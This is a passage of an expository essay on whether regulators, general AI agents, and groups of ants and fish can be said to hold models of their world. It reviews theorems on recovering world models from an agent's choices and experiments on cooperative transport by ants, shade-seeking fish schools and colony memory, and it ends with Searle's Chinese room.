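A person with the same information would reason similarly. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the temperature was 19, 20 or 21 would expect it to be 20, 21 or 22 at the next step. If the sensor then sent a high signal, they would conclude it was 22. The thermostat turns off, and its new belief, "20, 21 or 22", includes the right answer. If there was no signal, the person would conclude it was 20 or 21, while the thermostat stays on and returns to the vaguer "19, 20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues permit this vagueness because a reasoner may forget details, but they require the belief to include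 every temperature that the evidence allows.

Their theorem guarantees that these lists update consistently and never include a situation the observer counts as bad. It applies to agents that cannot see their whole environment, and to organisms that regulate their own bodies as well as devices that regulate a room. It covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

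The thermostat's beliefs depend partly on the observer. An observer who tolerates any temperature from 18 to 23 could choose a larger regulating set and say that the same thermostat, when on, believes only that the temperature is between 18 and 22. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They think that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the interpretation.

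Under the theorem, an observer can also ascribe beliefs to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can assign it only one belief, that the situation is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and influence where she looks next. The Watt governor would fall somewhere in between, but they have not yet worked out how to measure the difference.

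Because the theorem covers every success, being able to ascribe a model to a robot or an insect shows only that it succeeds. How much the ascribed belief varies with the system's state is more informative. In the thermostat it varies a little, since knowing whether the heater is on rules out only one of the four temperatures. Dennett's criterion is stricter than the theorem and excludes the doorstop, because ascribing beliefs to a doorstop doesn't help anyone predict its behavior.

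### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what a researcher can find out about the real environment from an agent's choices. They wanted a result that did not rely on ascription. They point out that one can use a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, so the fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

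The environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*. A *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error in each. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions available, and chooses between them without randomness.

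The agent must also be general. Its goal can be a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about how the agent works or how it learned.

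Suppose a robot uses a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A researcher who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door on ten separate visits, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. Or it can turn right and do the same, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the turn that is more likely to succeed.

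The door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability about 0.38, and at most three times with probability about 0.65. An optimal robot therefore turns right when r is 0, 1 or 2, and left when r is 3 or more. The researcher needs to see only its first move. A switch at 3 means that each push opens the door with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, and goals with more pushes narrow the range. If the researcher repeats the procedure for every state, action and result, the estimates together form a model of the whole building. A robot that isn't optimal may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimates less precise.

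For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticky door and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best agent's success rate, the error is at most about 0.065 at a depth of 1,000. The bound is less useful for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at a depth of 100 and δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the event's probability, so a fairly capable agent need not have learned about it.

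Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results need not reveal any limits on the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal at every goal it must reach with its next step. Such an agent may have to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Brooks's robots, which do one thing well by reacting to what is in front of them, therefore don't meet the conditions of the theorem about recovering a model. Conant and Ashby's greenhouse regulator doesn't meet them either, which is one reason the theorem can't be used to support their claim about all good regulators.

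In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for more reliable agents. The result is encouraging, though the environment was far simpler than most real ones.

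### Chance and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. When δ is lower, the agent must favour the likelier option whenever the difference is large enough, so the researcher can look for the point where its preference changes. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.02 when the goal involves a thousand pushes.

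Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The researcher can ask the robot to choose between having the door open once and having it fail to open several times in a row. If the door has a 30 per cent chance of opening, the robot prefers three failures (probability 0.34) to one opening, but not four (0.24). If the robot is optimal, the researcher can infer from these two choices that the door opens on between about 28 and 32 per cent of pushes.

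The result about hidden states applies even to a robot that cannot tell any place from any other. The robot can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it. With no time limit, it will eventually do this as many times as the goal requires, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it picks the more likely result.

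Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and traces it to how the researcher phrases the goals. They refer to the real states of the building, so an agent that reliably picks the right option must have information about those states. If the goals concerned only what the robot can observe, it could succeed without that information. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The theorem also assumes that the robot is competent, without explaining how a robot that cannot tell places apart could have learned how sticky the door is. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for claims about real agents with poor senses.

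### Information, storage and understanding

Richens and colleagues' theorem is about an agent's *policy*, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Suppose an engineer who has measured the sticky door gives a robot eleven instructions: turn right if r is 0, 1 or 2, and left if r is from 3 to 10. These instructions and a routine for finding and pushing the door are all the robot needs to answer the researcher's questions correctly. Its policy contains information about how often the door opens, which an outsider can extract by finding where the instructions change. But the robot could not use this information to decide whether to take another route.

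That robot would fail at most other goals, whereas the theorem assumes success at all goals up to a given depth. A longer list of instructions could cover them in principle, but Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows very quickly. Even a world with two states and two actions has more than a trillion sequences of ten subgoals, and the number of goals that offer a choice among those sequences has more than 300 billion digits. No physical system could store a separate instruction for each goal, so one that succeeds at nearly all of them must reuse something, and estimates of the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a common cause of the kind Davies looked for, but it depends on the limits of physical storage, which the theorem doesn't mention.

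Wentworth's repair comes closer to showing that a system stores a usable model, since his regulator must store information and act on it later. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent is optimal. Nayebi turns predictions into bets between two outcomes. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent with the same memory after both will bet badly after at least one of them. So if an agent sees only part of its environment and rarely bets badly, its memory must differ between such histories.

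That memory might still be hard to read. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told what situation they are in and have to infer it from experience. Their memory must contain the relevant information, and the paper examines what further conditions would allow someone to decode the effects of actions from it. For neural networks, Richens and colleagues note that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations of a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. Researchers still have to locate that model and test whether the network uses it, for instance by intervening on the activations.

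No theorem here shows that an agent understands anything, and Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to draw deeper conclusions about what their agents know. On Hills's account, an agent that understood why the door sticks would have to be able to explain it, for example by citing swollen wood or rusty hinges, and a probability of 0.3 is not such an explanation. Evans's comparison with the rat is more favourable to the agent, because a general agent's behaviour reflects what it has learned about the door in every goal that involves the door. This makes it more like a person with a belief than like the rat. Dennett might think this versatility is enough to say that the agent understands how the door behaves. But Richens and colleagues assume the versatility at the start, so anyone who regards it as understanding could have said so without the proof.

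## Ant and fish groups that track what their members do not

The theorems about regulators and world models concern an agent as a whole. In a group of animals, researchers can also study the members and compare what each can detect with what the group responds to. If a group follows a regularity that no member detects, the members' effects on one another must at least partly explain how. The best-studied examples are ants that carry food together and fish that follow shade.

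The longhorn crazy ant (*Paratrechina longicornis*) is about 2.5 millimetres long. When an ant finds food too big to carry alone, she lays a scent trail back to the nest, and other ants follow it to the food. They grip the food in their jaws and carry it towards the nest together. According to *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023), carriers keep letting go while others take their places, and newly attached ants act as temporary leaders because they know where the nest is. But an ant can walk through gaps that are too narrow for the load, so the group may get stuck on a route that she could walk alone.

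### A maze of random cubes

Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered cubes less than a centimetre wide over a board measuring 70 by 50 centimetres. The ants had to carry a silicone ring, 1 centimetre in radius, that the researchers had kept overnight in a bag of cat food. Single ants could slip between the cubes almost anywhere, but the ring often got caught in pockets formed by clusters of cubes, and the ants then had to carry it away from the nest to get it out. Without cubes, they took less than a minute and a half on average to bring the ring to the nest side of the board, and the researchers gave them eight minutes to do so in the mazes.

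Gelblum and colleagues measured the difficulty of a maze by its coverage, the share of the board that the centre of the ring could not reach. The ants solved mazes with up to 55 per cent coverage, or 300 cubes. At about 60 per cent, the blocked areas begin to join up across the board, and the number of solvable mazes drops sharply.

To find out why the ants succeeded, the researchers simulated a disc that drifts towards the nest, like a ball rolling down a pinball table, and receives random jolts. They fitted the drift and the jolts to the ants' movements on an empty board and ran the disc 200 times through each maze. The disc did as well as the ants among isolated cubes, because the disc and the ants' ring both roll around a cube. The ants did better among clusters, by a margin that grew with the number of cubes until the mazes became too dense for either. The gap remained when the researchers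 changed the strength of the jolts, and when they added a rule that altered the jolts or picked a new direction at random whenever the disc got stuck. This suggests that the ants were not freeing the ring by random movement alone.

The disc had no information about anything it wasn't touching. A team of ants has information about the area around its load, because many ants that are not carrying wander around a trapped load, almost all within 10 centimetres of it. One of these ants may arrive by a route around the obstacle, take hold of the load, and steer the team for up to 10 centimetres. Gelblum and colleagues therefore gave the disc a comparable range. Whenever it got stuck, it headed for a few seconds towards a point on the obstacle's edge, at most 10 centimetres away, from which it could get past. This disc did almost as well as the ants. It did worse with a shorter range and no better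 with a longer one.

The simulation shows how much information would be enough, but not how the ants supply it, because the program looks up the shape of the obstacle. The figure of 10 centimetres is an upper limit, since it is based on where the ants walk and not on what they pass on. In a more direct test, when ants were blocked from entering a trap by roundabout routes, the team explored significantly less of it.

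The ants also have a limited range. When the shortest way out of a pocket was up to about 12 centimetres long, the distance the ants carried the ring rose in proportion to that length. In deeper pockets, the distance they carried it rose much faster. Deep pockets were rare, however, and 93.6 per cent of the pockets in the mazes the ants could solve were within their range.

The reason is mathematical. When obstacles lie at random and are sparse enough to leave a way through, the chance of meeting a barrier falls exponentially with its size. Gelblum and colleagues proved that a traveller can then take nearly the shortest route with a sensing range that grows only as the logarithm of the distance. A journey of a million steps needs twice the range of a journey of a thousand. If a step is 1 centimetre, a foraging range of 10 metres is 1,000 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, which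 matches the ants' 10 centimetres. The match is suggestive at best, because the proof multiplies the logarithm by an unspecified constant, and the researchers say their figures are not meant to be precise.

### Scent marks that point the wrong way

An ant can influence the carriers without touching the load. In *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* (2016), Fonio, Heyman and colleagues filmed the ants that accompany a load. Many of these ants repeatedly touched the ground with the tip of the abdomen. Each touch left a spot of undecane, a scent that evaporates fast and attracts other ants for about a minute. Near the load, the ants left 1.4 marks a second. When the researchers kept them from learning where the nest was, the rate fell to about one mark every 1,000 seconds.

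On open ground, each mark carried 1.39 bits of information about the direction of the nest, where one bit halves the range of possibilities. The team used only part of this information, since an average mark affected the load's direction by the equivalent of 0.35 bits. Ten marks appear in about seven seconds, and if their effects add up, they supply 3.5 bits, enough to narrow the direction from 360 degrees to about 32.

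These marks differ from an ordinary trail. The first ant to find the food marks the entire way home, which was 6 metres in the experiment, but ants accompanying the load usually began near it and marked for less than 10 centimetres. The team often wandered off the marks, and the ants then laid new ones in front of it.

Fonio and colleagues used an 80-centimetre wall to show how this loose following helps. A slit in the middle let ants through but not the load, so the marks near it led the team towards a gap it could not use. In one version, ants could also walk around the ends of the wall, and some left marks along it. The team left the slit, moved along the wall and got past. The average time it took to reach a given distance from the slit grew in proportion to the distance. In the other version, the researchers blocked the ends, so nearly all the marks led to the slit, and the time grew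 exponentially with distance. The load pressed against a wall in both versions, so contact with the wall cannot by itself explain the ants' success in the first.

Fonio and colleagues compare the team to someone driving through a country where a hurricane has turned some of the road signs around. If she obeys every sign, she may drive in a loop, and if she ignores them all, she gets no help from the correct ones. They proved that on a grid with few enough wrong signs, a driver who obeys each sign with some fixed probability, and otherwise turns at random, arrives in time proportional to the distance. In simulations, probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 worked well across a wide range of conditions.

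The same rule explains why the enclosed wall was so hard. Suppose the team follows the marks 80 per cent of the time, a value that fitted the ants' behaviour, and otherwise goes left or right at random. If all the marks along the wall point the correct way, the team goes that way nine times out of ten. If they all point back to the slit, it moves away from the slit only once in ten steps, and getting each step farther away takes on average about nine times as long as the one before.

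The marks usually point correctly towards the nest, even when they are wrong for the load. No ant has to recognise which marks are misleading. Because the team follows marks unreliably, it can get away from the misleading ones, as long as some ants have found and marked another route.

### Clearing a path before the load arrives

In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) describe behavior that looks much more like planning. While some ants haul a load, others pick up pieces of gravel ahead of it and drop them to one side.

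To study this, the researchers replaced the gravel with 1.5-millimetre beads and pinned the food down so that it could not smear the beads with its scent. In 25 trials, the ants cleared 292 beads. Most had been about 4 centimetres from the food on the side nearest the nest, and the ants carried them about 5 centimetres and dropped them off the route. Clearing helped the ants move large loads, which took a median of 12.8 seconds to get through an empty corridor and 182.3 seconds when the ants first had to clear some 70 beads. An ant with a crumb took 1 second in the empty corridor and 2 seconds in the full one. The ants cleared few beads when clearing would not help. They removed 259 beads in four trials with one large item, but only 12 in six trials with a heap of crumbs of the same food.

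In one trial, only eight of the 18 clearing ants that the researchers tracked had touched the food, so the others presumably did not clear the path because they expected the load. Almost all clearers had met a fresh scent mark. One researcher picked 155 occasions on which an ant touched a bead, and another, who did not know how each had ended, looked for a mark laid within 2 centimetres of the bead in the preceding two seconds. The second researcher found a mark in 97.2 per cent of the cases in which the ant went on to remove the bead, and marks were far rarer in the others. Crowding made no detectable difference. Ants that cleared a bead had met a median of 8.5 other ants in the ten seconds beforehand, compared with 10 for those that left it alone.

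This explains how ants that know nothing about the load can clear beads at the right time. Seventeen of the 22 ants returning from a large item laid marks, compared with 10 of the 42 returning from crumbs. A large item also attracts many more ants, so a wandering ant is much more likely to find a bead and a fresh mark together. The marks lie mainly between the load and the nest, along the way the load will travel.

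The researchers then looked for a case in which the trigger would occur when clearing was not needed. They offered the ants tuna oil, which ants do not have to carry together but which made about 90 per cent of visiting ants lay marks. Some ants cleared beads even though there was no load to clear a path for.

Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman take their results as strong evidence that an individual ant has no internal representation of the purpose of clearing. The tuna oil shows that an ant can clear without personal knowledge of a load, but it would also fool an ant that took the marks as a sign that a load was coming. A simple reflex explains the removal of the first bead with fewer assumptions. Later removals may be more complicated, because about a quarter of the clearers removed several beads, one of them 64, mostly without a new mark to prompt them. Some kept returning to the same sector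 around the food, so the ant's own memory may be involved.

### The T-shaped load

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which ants and people tried to move a T-shaped object through two narrow doorways. Scent marks were of little use in this task. The most obvious first move is wrong, and the T fits through only after an indirect series of turns. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions, so that ants and people could attempt it alone or in teams. The ants' T smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway.

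The largest version took 26 people, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, an account by the laboratory that ran the experiment. Some human teams could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and could neither speak nor gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants did. Marco Giancotti gives approximate success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, a commentary that quotes the study at length:

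| Solver | Success |
|---|---|
| Single ants | very few solved it |
| About 7 ants | half the time, eventually |
| About 80 ants | every time, given enough attempts |
| Single people | 60 per cent in under 13 attempts |
| Teams of people, no talking | 17 per cent in under 13 attempts |
| Teams of people, talking | 75 per cent in under 13 attempts |

The rates for ants and people are not directly comparable, but people did better on average, and only the best ant teams beat the worst human ones. Ants did better in larger groups, while people who could not talk did worse in groups than alone.

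Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' performance quite closely in a simulation with two rules. An ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that, she tends to pull in whatever direction the load is moving at the point where she holds it, and this tendency is stronger in larger teams. Neither rule refers to doorways or to the shape of the load. The researchers assume that real ants likewise ignore the geometry of the particular problem.

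Large teams did better because they had what Dreyer and colleagues call a short-term collective memory. Physically, this is the load's tendency to keep moving in the same direction, which persists because most carriers pull the way the load is already going. Suppose all the ants pull east with equal force, then two turn and pull west. In a team of four the forces cancel, but in a team of forty, 90% of the original force remains. More ants come and go in a large team, but the others also follow the motion more closely, so a few newcomers seldom turn the load around. A team's present direction therefore depends on its earlier direction, even if none of the ants remembers it.

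This memory changes how the T explores the maze. In small teams it jerks about at random and revisits dead ends, while in large ones it hits a wall and slides along it until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. Occasionally the load leaves the wall and hits it somewhere else, which prevents it from circling forever. The memory holds only a direction of movement, not a record of the corners the team has already tried.

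People have better memories than ants and can plan ahead, but they could not convey a plan by pulling on a handle. In the silent teams, the first few people to pull settled the direction, in effect by majority vote, and the rest quickly complied. They usually made the most obvious move, and the puzzle is designed to make that move fail. Part of the problem may have been that people standing around a large object cannot see the whole maze. Talking teams spent tens of seconds in discussion before they moved, but the Weizmann Institute reports that they still performed about as well as their average member and no better than their best. Ants that all follow the same simple rules avoid this problem because no ant has a plan of its own to convey.

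### What the informed ants contribute

A sceptic would be partly right to say that in all these experiments a few well-informed ants do the thinking and the others supply the force. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the Weizmann team, told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that collective motion helps a load roll over rocks but would leave it stuck in cul-de-sacs, and that the navigational know-how of individual ants helps to "free the group from dead ends". The cube-maze results support this, since the simulated disc without information from farther away did much worse than the ants.

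But these ants do not know the load's route. A newcomer knows the direction of the nest and perhaps the way she came, which may be too narrow for the load. If every carrier simply headed toward the nest, a team that met a wall would press against it. In experiments, the load swings from side to side along the wall in a fairly regular rhythm. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* found that this rhythm results from conflicting forces within the team, and cannot arise if every ant knows the way and the load follows their average pull. A mathematical model by Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, predicts that a load at a wall with a slit may either swing along the wall or settle at the slit, so the swings do not guarantee an escape. This is consistent with the trouble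 the ants had when Fonio and colleagues blocked the ends of the wall in their experiment.

A leader's influence also depends on how ready the team is to follow. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* describes a robot that played the leader's part by nudging a load that turned on a hinge. The robot had to push as hard as two or three ants to reverse the load's direction completely, although a single ant can cause a series of smaller turns. The team was most responsive when its size was near the point at which disorderly pulling becomes coordinated.

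The informed ants supply information that the carriers lack, and the team turns it into a route that no single ant needs to have worked out. In the T puzzle, newcomers contribute only a pull towards the nest, which is often the wrong direction. These abilities do not make the group generally cleverer than its members. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) points out that even the most complex collective mechanisms known in insects are simple compared with the neural circuits that one ant uses to find her nest by path integration.

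### Fish that follow a moving shadow

Golden shiners, small freshwater fish that prefer dark water, can find it as a group without scouts. For *Emergent sensing of complex environments by mobile animal groups* (2013), Andrew Berdahl, Colin Torney and colleagues projected a shifting pattern of light and shade into a tank. A school could reach the darker water, although individual fish barely responded to the direction in which the light grew dimmer. Each fish swam faster in bright water and slower in dark, and chose its direction mainly by the positions of its neighbours.

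Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, write the rule for speed as

s = s_min + L(s_max − s_min),

where L is the local light level, from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. Suppose that the slowest speed is 2 centimetres per second and the fastest is 12. Two fish swim east side by side, with the darker water to the south. The southern fish is at a light level of 0.2 and swims at 4 centimetres per second, while the northern one is at 0.6 and swims at 8.

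Shiners are attracted to neighbours a few body lengths away, so suppose each fish turns 30 degrees towards the other. The northern fish moves south at 8 × sin 30° = 4 centimetres per second, and the southern fish moves north at 2. The midpoint between them moves south at 1 centimetre per second, towards the dark, although neither fish detected which direction was darker. If both had swum at the same speed, the midpoint would not have moved north or south. The difference in their speeds corresponds to the light gradient and steers the pair down it, so the pair has a small model of the gradient, but only while the gradient acts on the pair.

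In a larger school, slower fish also accumulate in dark water, so the position of a fish's neighbours indicates where the dark water is. Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, explain how this lets a school follow a moving patch. As conditions worsen for the fish at the trailing edge, they speed up and turn towards neighbours still in the patch, and so catch up with it.

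Hein and colleagues tested how much neighbours matter by simulating the evolution of a population of 500 animals that followed such rules. Animals that evolved to be attracted to one another could track a moving patch, and on average they experienced resource levels more than five times as high as animals that ignored their neighbours, which could not track it. When there were two patches of different sizes, the population divided between them in proportion to their sizes, though no animal could assess the size of a patch or tell how many there were. These results show that the rules are sufficient in a simulation, but showing that fish actually work this way requires evidence from real fish.

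Puckett and colleagues compared shiners with rummy-nose tetras, an unrelated species. They filmed schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128 fish in a shallow tank about 1.8 metres long, with five five-minute trials for each species and school size. A projector cast a dark spot that wandered at 5.7 centimetres per second through flickering noise. For each fish, the researchers calculated the direction of its neighbours and that in which the light dimmed fastest, then checked which better matched the fish's acceleration. Shiners turned mainly towards their neighbours, whereas tetras turned mainly down the light gradient.

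The tetras stayed in the dark better than the shiners, so detecting the gradient individually seems to work better than relying on the school. But the shiners were about 50% longer and swam farther apart, which complicates the comparison because a large school of them extended past the edge of the dark spot. At 128 fish, the shiners were already doing about as well as a school covering that much area could.

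Puckett and colleagues use the same fact to explain why their results differ from the earlier study's. Berdahl's team had found that larger schools of shiners tracked the dark better, but in this experiment school size made no significant difference. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the trials with smaller shiners or a larger spot, which the researchers did not do. They also tested no school of fewer than 16, so their own evidence that a single shiner cannot sense the gradient is indirect. It comes from fish that were following one another, whose movements matched the gradient only weakly.

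They then simulated fish that weigh the direction of the gradient against that of their neighbours. Giving more weight to the gradient generally brought the school closer to the dark spot but also made the fish drift apart, until the school broke up and each fish was more exposed to predators. At an intermediate weight, the fish stayed closest together and still tracked the spot nearly as well as possible. The real tetras' behaviour was consistent with this setting. Large simulated schools benefited less than small ones from individual members' ability to sense the gradient.

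## Where a colony's knowledge is held, and whether anyone understands

Red wood ants in European forests use the same trails to the same trees year after year, although no single ant remembers the whole network. The crazy ants at a wall and the shiners under a moving shadow responded to things acting on them at the time. The wood ants' routes have to last through a winter under the snow, so something must store them. The routes could be stored in the ants' own memories, the marks they leave on the ground, or the pattern of their encounters with one another. Or the colony's model may exist only in an observer's description.

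### Memories inside the ants

Individual wood ants hold much of their colony's knowledge in memory. In the essay *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony than you realised*, published by the World Economic Forum, the biologist Deborah Gordon describes what the Finnish researcher Rainer Rosengren saw in spring. Young ants left the nest with older ones, followed the older ants' usual routes, and kept to them after their guides had died. The colony's network therefore consists of routes that different ants remember and pass on.

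Ants that have both a scent trail and a memory of where food was often rely more on memory. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) reviews an experiment with a giant tropical ant species in a Y-shaped maze that had sugar water at the end of one branch. Ants returning from the sugar water marked the paper on the floor with scent, and the researchers then moved the marked paper to the other branch. Most inexperienced ants followed the scent, while most experienced ones went where they had found food before.

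A scent trail may not show which way is home. When researchers rotated a trail by 180 degrees under desert harvester ants that were heading home, the ants kept walking in the direction given by path integration, although this now took them outward along the trail. Forks can help, because the branches typically diverge by about 60 degrees. An ant coming home along one branch can turn about 30 degrees into the main trail or about 120 degrees into the other branch, and the smaller turn leads to the nest. But this helps only if something in the ant registers that she is heading home.

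In desert harvester ants, the scent also affects which memories an ant uses. These ants walk out along a scented column, then spread out to look for seeds. If the column ends 20 metres north of the nest and an ant finds a seed 6 metres east of that point, she first walks 6 metres west from memory. Contact with the scent then releases a second memory, which takes her 20 metres south. If she doesn't meet the scent, she searches for it. When researchers exposed ants to the scent before they had got back to the column, the ants combined the two memories. In this example, the ant would head straight for the nest, about 17 degrees west of south. She doesn't use the second memory without the scent, even though the scent contains neither the distance nor the direction.

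### Marks as a shared memory

*Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* describes stigmergic signals as local in space but not in time, because a mark can guide ants that pass long after it was made. In many species, ants strengthen a trail only on the way back from food they found worth collecting, and the scent evaporates. A trail's strength therefore depends on how many ants have succeeded recently.

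Suppose each successful ant adds one unit of scent and a tenth of the scent evaporates every minute. With five successful ants a minute, the trail levels off at 50 units. If the food runs out, about 17 units are left after ten minutes. No ant has to count the others or remember how many there were. The trail is a rough record, because ants vary in how much scent they lay for food of the same quality.

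This sort of memory doesn't require a society. A solitary queen may build a nest without any internal representation of the finished structure, by using what she has already built as a record of her progress and responding to it at each stage.

*Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) describes external marks of this kind using active inference. In that theory, an agent's *generative model* consists of probabilities for what it will sense in each state of the world and for how its actions will change that state. In an *extended generative model*, the physical environment, rather than the agent, holds some of these probabilities. Friedman and colleagues compare this to traffic lights, which spare drivers much of the work of predicting what other drivers will do.

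The simulated colony lives in a T-shaped maze on a grid of 40 by 40 squares, with the nest at the foot of the T and food in one of the arms. At each step, an ant senses the scent, on a scale from 1 to 10, in its own square and the eight around it. It then moves to one of these nine squares at random, with a higher chance of choosing those with more scent. An ant that has found the food adds scent to the squares it crosses on its way home, and it also tends to move towards the nest. The program stores the scent levels of all 1,600 squares in one table, which is the colony's map. Each ant has access to only the nine entries for the squares it can sense, so every ant reads and alters small parts of the map but none contains it.

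The food changed arms every 500 steps in a 2,000-step run. Colonies of 10, 30, 50 and 70 ants all found the food and recruited other ants to it. In the illustrated run, which had 70 ants, the trail built up in one arm and gradually shifted to the other after the food moved. Friedman and colleagues report that this shift did not occur when they removed the ants' preference for scent. A trail that no ant follows still records where ants have been, but it isn't a model because it doesn't guide anything.

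The map can be wrong, since the trail leads to an empty arm just after the food moves. Friedman and colleagues explain the colony's recovery partly by evaporation. But they put a spot's chance of losing any scent at 0.01 per cent per step, which comes to only about 5 per cent over 500 steps. Random wandering and new marks in the other arm probably contributed more.

The simulation shows that ants with no map of the maze can find and exploit food that moves. It doesn't show that real ants do it this way, and Friedman and colleagues say they are using active inference as a statistical tool, not to describe what ants are "really doing". They present representative runs, and they didn't vary the maze's size or the amount of scent each ant laid, or compare their ants with simpler ones. An ant with a reflex for stepping towards stronger scent might do just as well, and the map would still be outside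 the ants. The result therefore gives little reason to think each ant represents probabilities.

An observer could also describe the whole colony as one reasoner with beliefs about the food, as the theorem of Virgo and colleagues allows for any successful regulator. That description is optional, but the ants need the table of scent levels and would have to find the food again by wandering if someone erased it.

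### What the ants' encounters hold

Some of the information that guides an ant colony is in how full a forager's crop, or food-storage organ, is, rather than in an ant's memory or on the ground. *Camponotus sanctus* foragers bring home liquid food in the crop and feed nestmates mouth to mouth. They go out less often as the colony fills up, at a rate proportional to its remaining hunger. Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement rule*, tracked foragers carrying fluorescent food. A forager tended to move deeper into the nest while her crop was more than 45 per cent full, and towards the exit once it was emptier.

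Each nestmate takes on average 15 per cent of the space left in its own crop. If all crops are the same size and the forager starts with a full one, nestmates that are 10 per cent full each take about 13.5 per cent of a cropful, and she begins to drift towards the exit after five feedings. If they are 90 per cent full, each takes 1.5 per cent, and she needs 37 feedings. She therefore leaves later when the colony is fuller, without having sensed how hungry it is.

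In a simulation with 89 nestmates, these rules reproduced the relation between hunger and foraging. The simulated forager leaves the nest when she happens to reach the exit, not because she decides to. The rate at which her crop empties corresponds to the colony's hunger and controls how soon she goes out again, so the rate is a model of that hunger, though nothing stores it. This correspondence depends on the ants mixing well enough for her to meet a fair sample of them. The same laboratory had earlier proposed that foragers sense how fast they are unloading as well as how much they carry. The simulation shows that sensing the load alone would be enough, but it doesn't rule out the earlier proposal.

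Gordon's experiments with harvester ants found longer-lasting effects. She put toothpicks where workers had to clear them away, blocked foraging trails, or created a disturbance that the patrolling ants tried to repel. Each directly affected only one group of workers, but other groups changed their activity too, because ants decide whether to work partly by how often they meet ants doing other tasks. After she repeated a disturbance for a few days, the colonies kept behaving as if it were still happening. Ants had changed tasks and positions, and the pattern of encounters took time to return to normal. Gordon concludes that no individual ant remembered anything but that, in some sense, the colony did.

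Gordon uses "memory" broadly, for any change due to past events, so even a tree remembers a lost branch by growing bark around the wound. In that sense, an ant that has changed jobs also remembers something. The altered pattern would count as a model only if it guided the colony because it corresponds to the disturbance, for example by helping the ants respond faster when the toothpicks came back. Her essay doesn't report a test of this.

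Gordon also found that older colonies behave more steadily. The greater the disturbance, the more likely older colonies were to concentrate on foraging, while younger colonies reacted more strongly. The ants in old colonies are no older or wiser than those in young ones. A worker lives for a year at most, while a colony lives for 20 to 30 years, as long as its queen. Gordon suggests that older colonies are steadier because they are larger, so each ant meets more of the others. If she is right, the difference comes from growth, and a colony that reached the same size without ever being disturbed should be just as steady.

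### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle describes a thought experiment in which a system seems to understand Chinese although the only person in it does not. He was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has mental states. He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to others, identifying the symbols only by their shapes. His answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by their form, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

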